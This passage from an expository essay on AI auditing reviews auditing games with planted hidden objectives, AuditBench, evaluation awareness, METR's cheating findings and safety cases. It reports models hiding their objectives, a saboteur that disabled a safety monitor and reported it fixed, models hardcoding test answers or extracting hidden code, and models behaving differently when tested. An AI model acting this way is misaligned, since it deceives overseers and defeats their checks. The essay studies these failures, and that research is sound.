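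Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that looking inside models has problems as serious as those of testing their behaviour. Researchers miss features and have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models may also contain many messy rules for special cases alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers tend to find. Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, with probes that take little compute as an early check. He is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is deceptive than to show that a model isn't, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

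One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. They would then not need to prove that nothing bad was hidden in the rest. But another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts they cover.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the aim of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can reduce its behaviour to a paragraph a person can grasp. A summary would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They also cite a DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months identifying neurons involved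 in one task, but those neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation of a chatbot but weaker against an explanation of one kind of decision, since Cleo's warning about the mill was useful without summarizing the whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or change a model's general tendencies. DeepMind's success with a simple probe supports their view on detection. But a probe that detects harmful intent doesn't show the steps the network took to reach its answer, so it provides little process knowledge.

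The same is true of the scan that Amodei hopes for. A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing how the patient thinks. If Anthropic reaches its goal, a loan officer could learn that experts had checked the network for a long list of faults and found none. She would then be in Ada's position, but with better-equipped experts.

Since 2025, Nanda has given up more of his original hopes. Introducing a later interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Anthropic has continued its research, but its 2026 experiments with the Jacobian lens don't show how many of a model's problems the lens would catch. To measure this, researchers need a model with a problem they already know about. They can train a problem into a model and then ask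 others to find it.

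## What audits found when the answer was known

In an auditing game, one team secretly trains a fault into a model. Other people, who know nothing about the training, examine the model and report what they think is wrong, and the first team grades their reports. Real audits can't be graded this way because nobody knows the answer beforehand.

### A planted motive

Most later studies build on the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They based the game's fault on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate people's judgments of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can score well by exploiting them.

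Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents that treated these mistakes as established fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited mistakes that this training had never rewarded. The behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly liked them, so the researchers could be confident about why the model produced them and had one correct answer to grade audits against.

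At first the model's answers readily revealed that it was aiming for high scores, so the researchers also trained it to hide this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise answers that reveal it.

### Three teams out of four

Four teams investigated the model, three with a representative sample of its training data and one with only black-box access. After letting the teams investigate freely, Marks and colleagues showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with training data named the cause and listed the mistakes, but the fourth team did not find the cause.

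The auditors chatted with the model and catalogued its odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate in it. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also wrote the opening words of its answer so that it would continue as if writing private notes, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The breakthrough came when a team found the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. The team could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

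The fastest team found those documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher, who used features from a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated until finding one that responded to texts about reward models' mistakes.

Marks and colleagues gave the same sentence to an ordinary search program that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so the search needed nothing from inside the model. The researcher's result had looked like a major success for interpretability, but it did not show that the researcher had extracted something the model knew and would not say.

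Interpretability did better on a harder task, in which an auditor has only the omelette recipe and wants to know why it contains chocolate. Searching the training data with the recipe turns up other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe relate to reward models' mistakes, and by switching them on and off, the researchers found that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. Marks and colleagues still said they could not tell whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

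The winning answer is close to process knowledge. An auditor who knows that the model does whatever it believes reward models score highly can predict what it will do if it learns of a new mistake in those reward models, much as Cleo could work out how the loan network would treat the teacher who changed schools. But the auditors found the answer mostly by reading the training data, which developers seldom share with outsiders.

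### Why a real audit is harder

The auditors in this game knew that something was wrong with the model, and halfway through they received an example of it. A real auditor may have neither advantage. Marks and colleagues also warned that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents that fully explains them.

In a discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* on the LessWrong forum, one of the researchers wrote that training on documents that explicitly described the mistakes may also have made the model better able to put its reasons into words. With no prompt, the model mentioned reward models' mistakes in 2.4 per cent of the texts it wrote, which he called an artefact of the training. A reader pointed out that a fault could instead arise during reinforcement learning, when scores shape the model's behaviour and there may be no document to find. Another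 reader doubted that the fourth team was as skilled as professional jailbreakers. Only one team lacked access to the data, so the game can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

Some of the questioning methods also stopped working when other researchers repeated the training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. As in the original study, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation and continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour. With the original model, the first method had drawn out something about reward models' mistakes in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and the second in 11.4 per cent. After the new model was trained to resist such questioning, both methods drew out almost nothing.

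The researchers found one clue by looking inside, a single feature that was active when the model exploited quite different mistakes, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or putting a country's population in brackets. The feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers did not run a game with human teams, so they could not say whether an auditor would have recognised what it meant.

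### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and few expert auditors are available. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the 2025 game to AI agents (language models that can use tools and choose their own next steps). An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

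Agents that can repeat a game let researchers compare auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to admit the behaviour, either by showing it discreet answers alone or by also penalising confessions. This gave them 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

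The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It made 16 attempts at every model with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the tools came with a second model that wrote many varied prompts at once for the investigator.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
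| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to activations, and without the helper they did no better than chat alone. White-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent against 40.2 per cent for chat on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and not penalised for confessing. On the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, white-box tools did 3.8 points worse than chat. The average across all tools on those models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. None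 of the tools searched the training data, which had decided the 2025 game.

Some tools gave good evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code and presenting this as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a strong clue by picking out a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

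Other tools went unused or misled the investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the investigator never tried it. When it altered the model's activations to encourage honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads. Some tools did improve detection. With chat alone, the investigator detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, although two of the tools with helpers reached 15.

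Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This also applies to the experts behind Cleo's warning. A list of features from the loan network might include one for the paper mill, but an expert would still have to suspect that it mattered and test applicants who differed only in their employer.

The success rates indicate how much a clean report is worth. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If d is the share of faults the audit finds, the chance that a model with a clean report still has a fault is:

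0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

With d = 0.58, the rate for the best tool, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. With d = 0.222, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Even these figures are too favourable to the audits, because an auditor who submits ten guesses and is right about one has also made nine wrong accusations. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so the main test could not show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves recognisable traces inside a model.

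### What more access buys

The black-box team's failure in 2025 suggests that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a UK AI Security Institute game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. But access is only one of the things an auditor can ask for, and developers resist giving it because they want to protect trade secrets and private data.

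Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps an audit compared with other resources. They replaced the auditor with a small neural network trained to do one audit task, then varied how deeply it could access the audited model, how many queries or examples it had, and its size, as a measure of computing power.

One task was to estimate unfairness, in 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each. For a lender, the quantity would be the gap between the network's average decisions for two groups of applicants:

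gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

Giving a reasonably large simulated auditor more queries, up to 100, reduced the average error of its estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the auditor larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but letting it see inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between groups depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more of them. If a network approves half the applicants in each group and an auditor submits n applications, half from each group, the typical error of her estimate is about 1/√n, or 10 percentage points for 100 applications and 5 points for 400.

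Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, as if the auditor had asked about the baker and received the decision for another applicant, whom the network had judged the opposite way with about the same confidence. An auditor that saw only decisions scored 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made and however large it was. On average, seeing the number behind each decision raised the score by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the application the network actually processed.

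This result also matters for trust based on performance. Ben relies on an error rate, which is useless if the developer has swapped the answers. An auditor can detect the swap from the network's activations without understanding how the network makes its decisions.

The last task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie, and it was tested on four models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. In some training examples, the model had been instructed to deceive the user. With 3,000 examples but no view of the hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 after only 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, though Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception.

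The auditor did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in its training examples. With the most data and full access, it averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, models changed their usual answer because the user had expressed harmful intentions. On those lies, the auditor's score fell to about 0.5 for two of the models, and an auditor with access to hidden layers did worse than one with access only to word probabilities. More training examples also usually made the results slightly worse.

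Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditor had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. Such failures aren't inevitable, since the probe that Google DeepMind trained to detect harmful intent worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar examples. But an auditor who has validated a lie detector on one kind of lie can't assume it will work on another, and white-box access may make her more confident without making her conclusions more accurate.

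Goyal and colleagues tested only three tasks, two of them on very small classifiers, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. Still, their results are a reason to ask what an auditor was looking for before judging whether the auditor had enough access.

### When the auditor is a program

Developers already use AI agents in real audits. Besides the agent that played the 2025 game, Bricken and colleagues built one that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher names. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours and helped Anthropic examine Claude 4 before release. It collected many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to review.

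In an auditing game in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model that was undermining the company's own work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained two harmless models and three saboteurs, which made no special effort to escape detection. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. One researcher, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

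The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. Even the harmless models misbehaved more often than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It edited the monitor to detect nothing and then reported that it was fixed.

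The game was easy in one important respect because the saboteurs were not hiding. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model that recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might behave well throughout the audit and sabotage work afterwards.

A person who reads the conversation about the monitor has the evidence herself, so Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority can end with her. She knows what the model did, though not which computations led to it. If nobody reads the conversations, the chain ends with the agent's report, which in this game missed two saboteurs out of three. Having agents search and people check fits the finding that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. But some findings are much easier to check than others. Anyone who can read code can see that a model has disabled a monitor, but confirming a claim about what a feature represents takes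 experiments. A person who accepts an agent's claim without those experiments is relying on one neural network's account of another.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is itself an AI model. Auditing games are a partial answer, because researchers can score an agent on planted faults before anyone relies on it. But the score is a track record, so it supports only performance-based trust in the agent. If an agent had produced Cleo's warning about mill workers, she could use it just as she would use a human expert's. Unless a person had checked the finding, though, she would believe it because of the agent's past success, and the warning would not rest on any person's understanding of the network.

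## What an auditor can certify

The credit union might ask an outside auditor to certify how well the loan network did on a test, how it reaches its scores, that it has no hidden tendency of a certain kind, that the safeguards around it are adequate, or that the developer followed its own procedures. Each claim needs different evidence and goes out of date at a different rate.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What it covers | When it expires |
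|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | The network misjudged 80 of 1,000 past borrowers | Results on people like those it will score | The version tested, and similar applicants | When the developer retrains it or the applicants change |
| How it reaches its outputs | It favours people who work at the mill | An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of changes | The version examined, and the range of inputs tried | At the next retraining |
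| No hidden tendency | It does not mark down customers who have complained | A search with a known rate of finding such faults | The tendencies and settings searched | At the next retraining, or when someone finds a better way to search |
| Adequate safeguards | Loan officers catch most of its bad refusals | Attempts to get errors past the safeguard | The whole system in use, including staff and settings | When any part changes or someone finds a way round it |
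| Procedures followed | The developer tested this version before release | Records, interviews and repeats of some tests | One release or period | Never, as a fact about the past, but it says little about later releases |

Only the claim about how the network reaches its scores could put a loan officer in Cleo's position. A performance figure puts her in Ben's, and a statement that nobody found a hidden tendency puts her in Ada's. If she knows the developer followed its procedures, she has a reason to trust the company, a form of institution-based trust, but the network could still be poor.

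Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can behave differently, even with the same weights, once its developer changes its standing instructions, a filter on its answers or the tools it can use. They warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would reassess a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in between. Chatbot users usually don't know when an audit will expire, unlike a lender that retrains its network every January.

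### What 10,000 clean trials show

Measured performance looks like the easiest claim to certify, because the auditor only has to count. Suppose she gives a chatbot 10,000 questions about medicines and it never recommends a dangerous dose. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

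(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 trials, p is about 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. By this calculation, ten million uses could bring 3,000 dangerous recommendations. To show with the same confidence that ten million uses would bring no more than one on average, the auditor would need 30 million clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the zero-failure bound to papers from 1934 and 1983.

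Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test of 10,000 trials would clear a model that sometimes fails. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 36.8 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would pass 90.5 per cent of the time. Kaur still thinks that calling these tests worthless goes too far. For a model that fails once in a hundred uses, 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5 per cent.

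The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote 1,000 questions and reworded each one nine times, the answers within each group of ten would tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Her 10,000 trials then count as only about 5,300 independent ones, and the plausible failure rate rises to nearly 6 in 10,000.

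The auditor also has to ask the kinds of questions users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Kaur acknowledges that the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send, since the real messages were mostly ordinary use. But without some reason to think the test resembles real use, finding no failures in the test doesn't put an upper limit on failures in use.

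An auditor who searches cleverly can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a search flags 90 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model is faulty are multiplied by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 test prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 uses rather than once in 1,000. But someone has to measure the search's two rates on models known to have the fault and models known not to, as auditing games do for planted faults. Kaur says that laboratories often build such faulty models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

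*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents another way to reduce testing, by forecasting failures at the scale of real use from far fewer queries. Like the simple sum, the forecast depends on the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model detects that 99 per cent of an auditor's 10,000 trials are tests, and never fails in them. Only the other 100 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. If it never fails in those either, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be about 3 per cent, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. If it detects only 29 per cent of the trials and again never fails, the other 7,100 are informative, and the plausible failure rate falls to about 4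 in 10,000.

The auditor can't do this calculation without knowing how often the model recognised a test, and running more trials of the same kind may not help. Kaur notes that a model may settle on a single policy once it infers that it is under test. Every answer then follows from that one choice, which limits how much the auditor can learn from more answers.

The figure of 29 per cent comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (April 2026) describes. According to hugobowne's notes, *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations suggested that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A model can consider this without behaving differently, so the tests may have misled Anthropic less often than that.

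A model's text is a poor guide to whether the model has noticed that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that three things did not reliably go together in six models with published weights: whether the activations represented being under test, whether the text mentioned it, and whether changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. After eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

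The problem seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings, but that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

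Internal evidence might partly correct for a model behaving differently when it recognizes a test. An auditor with white-box access could train a probe to detect when the model represents itself as being under test. She could then exclude those trials and estimate the plausible failure rate from the rest. She could also suppress the representation and rerun the tests to see whether the model behaves worse.

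Both methods can fail in ways researchers have already seen. Goyal and colleagues' lie detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and a probe for test recognition could miss a cue that its training examples lacked. In *AuditBench*, altering a model's activations to make it more honest caused it to report faults it did not have. If a model behaves worse after suppression, the alteration itself might therefore be the cause, so the auditor would need to compare it with other changes of the same size. If the results held up, she could draw a conclusion about how the model behaves unobserved that no number of ordinary trials could establish.

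### Three figures for one model

Counting can also fail because examiners disagree about what to count. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the time skilled people need to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained.

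METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave an estimate beyond 270 hours, far outside the range METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement.

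METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The inference is reasonable, but a user should trust it differently from a measurement because it depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before METR published it.

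METR also found some reassurance in the model's bad behaviour. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it concealing misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably have noticed something worse. METR expects to worry more if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators cannot rule out such learned evasion by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

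### How sure the auditor is

The amount of access auditors get is central to the four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | The model's outputs, and some private information about one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
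| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, company documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

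An auditor at level 1 might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she might report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and suggested that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year with enough investment. They thought level 3 would be very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible. They estimated, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4.

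The levels grade confidence, not the kind of knowledge a user receives. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company kept to an agreement about training, yet give Cleo no information she could use. Claims about mechanism also come late on this scale. At level 2, auditors use a model's internals to look for hard-to-detect behaviour such as deliberate underperformance. Comprehensive interpretability research begins only at level 3, and its methods would still have the faults researchers found when they tested explanations of networks.

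### The argument behind a verdict

An auditor at level 2 or above would also check the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators and engineers formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they take the system out of service. AI developers have a harder task because the traditional method relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). That paper lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence a safety case can use, alongside test results, expert judgement and records from use.

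In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do that, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months looking for gaps in the safety case. They praised DeepMind's clarity and its decision to publish, but found that it had not defined severe harm, described the system around the model or said how long the case would remain valid. The missing expiry date mattered because developers work to improve models' situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, since these make products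 more useful. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, a billion dollars in losses, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to make the point.

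A safety case could be a good way to pass on process knowledge, since it sets out reasons that others can examine. But in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and a different group of colleagues warn that a safety case no longer proves that its makers understand the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI tools can produce coherent-looking documents that no person has understood. They want whoever decides to release a model to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. These abilities are close to Hills's list of what someone who understands can do. They devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also say that business customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model they build on,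 and that developers do not currently provide one.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and what they concluded. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 described interpretability methods, including attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features, as something the company had "experimented with" while investigating the model's behaviour. By June, Anthropic was drawing conclusions from these methods. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. That would be hard to show with behavioural tests alone. But the finding doesn't explain which computations led the model to act, so it gives a reader little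 help in predicting when the model will do it again.

Anthropic words its negative findings as reports of a search. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and said the company had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The value of such statements depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed.

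Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive faults of motive that nobody has found. It uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each of four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training and the assessment of their behaviour. Weaker claims can add up to a stronger one, since four independent lines of evidence that each halve the odds of a fault together cut the odds to a sixteenth. But the four lines of evidence may share a weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic for relying largely on models from the same family as evaluators in an earlier card, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The August report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

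These verdicts can go out of date quickly. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic rated the risk for its next models one step worse, at "low", saying it had become more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Yet it publishes risk reports only every three to six months, though it has begun to publish more in between (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

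Outsiders can also dispute where a result falls relative to a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November), Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment but rejected its conclusion that AI was not greatly speeding up the company's own research. METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, but Mowshowitz thought the two models were similar enough that Anthropic could not be confident in its conclusion.

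### Evidence from the wrong case

Sound internal evidence can still be misreported, and language models now help write some audit reports. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether a model's report depends on the evidence it cites. The auditor, a small open-weights model called Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify obligations, exceptions and similar issues in 60 passages from AI laws and policies, and cite its evidence. Some of that evidence described the internal activity of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, such as which sparse autoencoder features were active. In one condition, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor.

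Reviewers who had written their own account of each passage beforehand scored the reports from 1 to 5. High scores are good, except for misuse of evidence:

| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
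| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the wrong evidence, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor cited the wrong evidence about as often as the right evidence, an average of 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13, so a reader could not have spotted the problem by counting citations.

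The reports could be right because the auditor still had the passage in front of it. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions made sense would have accepted them and wrongly credited the internal evidence. Cleo would be worse off. If she read in a report that the network favours mill workers, she would have no passage to check the claim against, and an auditor that had misread the features would have no other evidence to correct its mistake.

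Both models in Yoo's experiment are small, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatch. Interpreting a policy text also differs from finding a fault in a network, where the internal evidence may be the main thing an auditor has. Combining both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports, but it also gave the auditor the most material, so Yoo can't say why it worked. The study also didn't test whether human auditors would be fooled.

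Yoo's control would still be an easy check for any audit firm that uses language models to write its reports. The firm could give the language model internal evidence from a different network and see whether its findings about the credit union's network change.

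## How a layperson can judge experts

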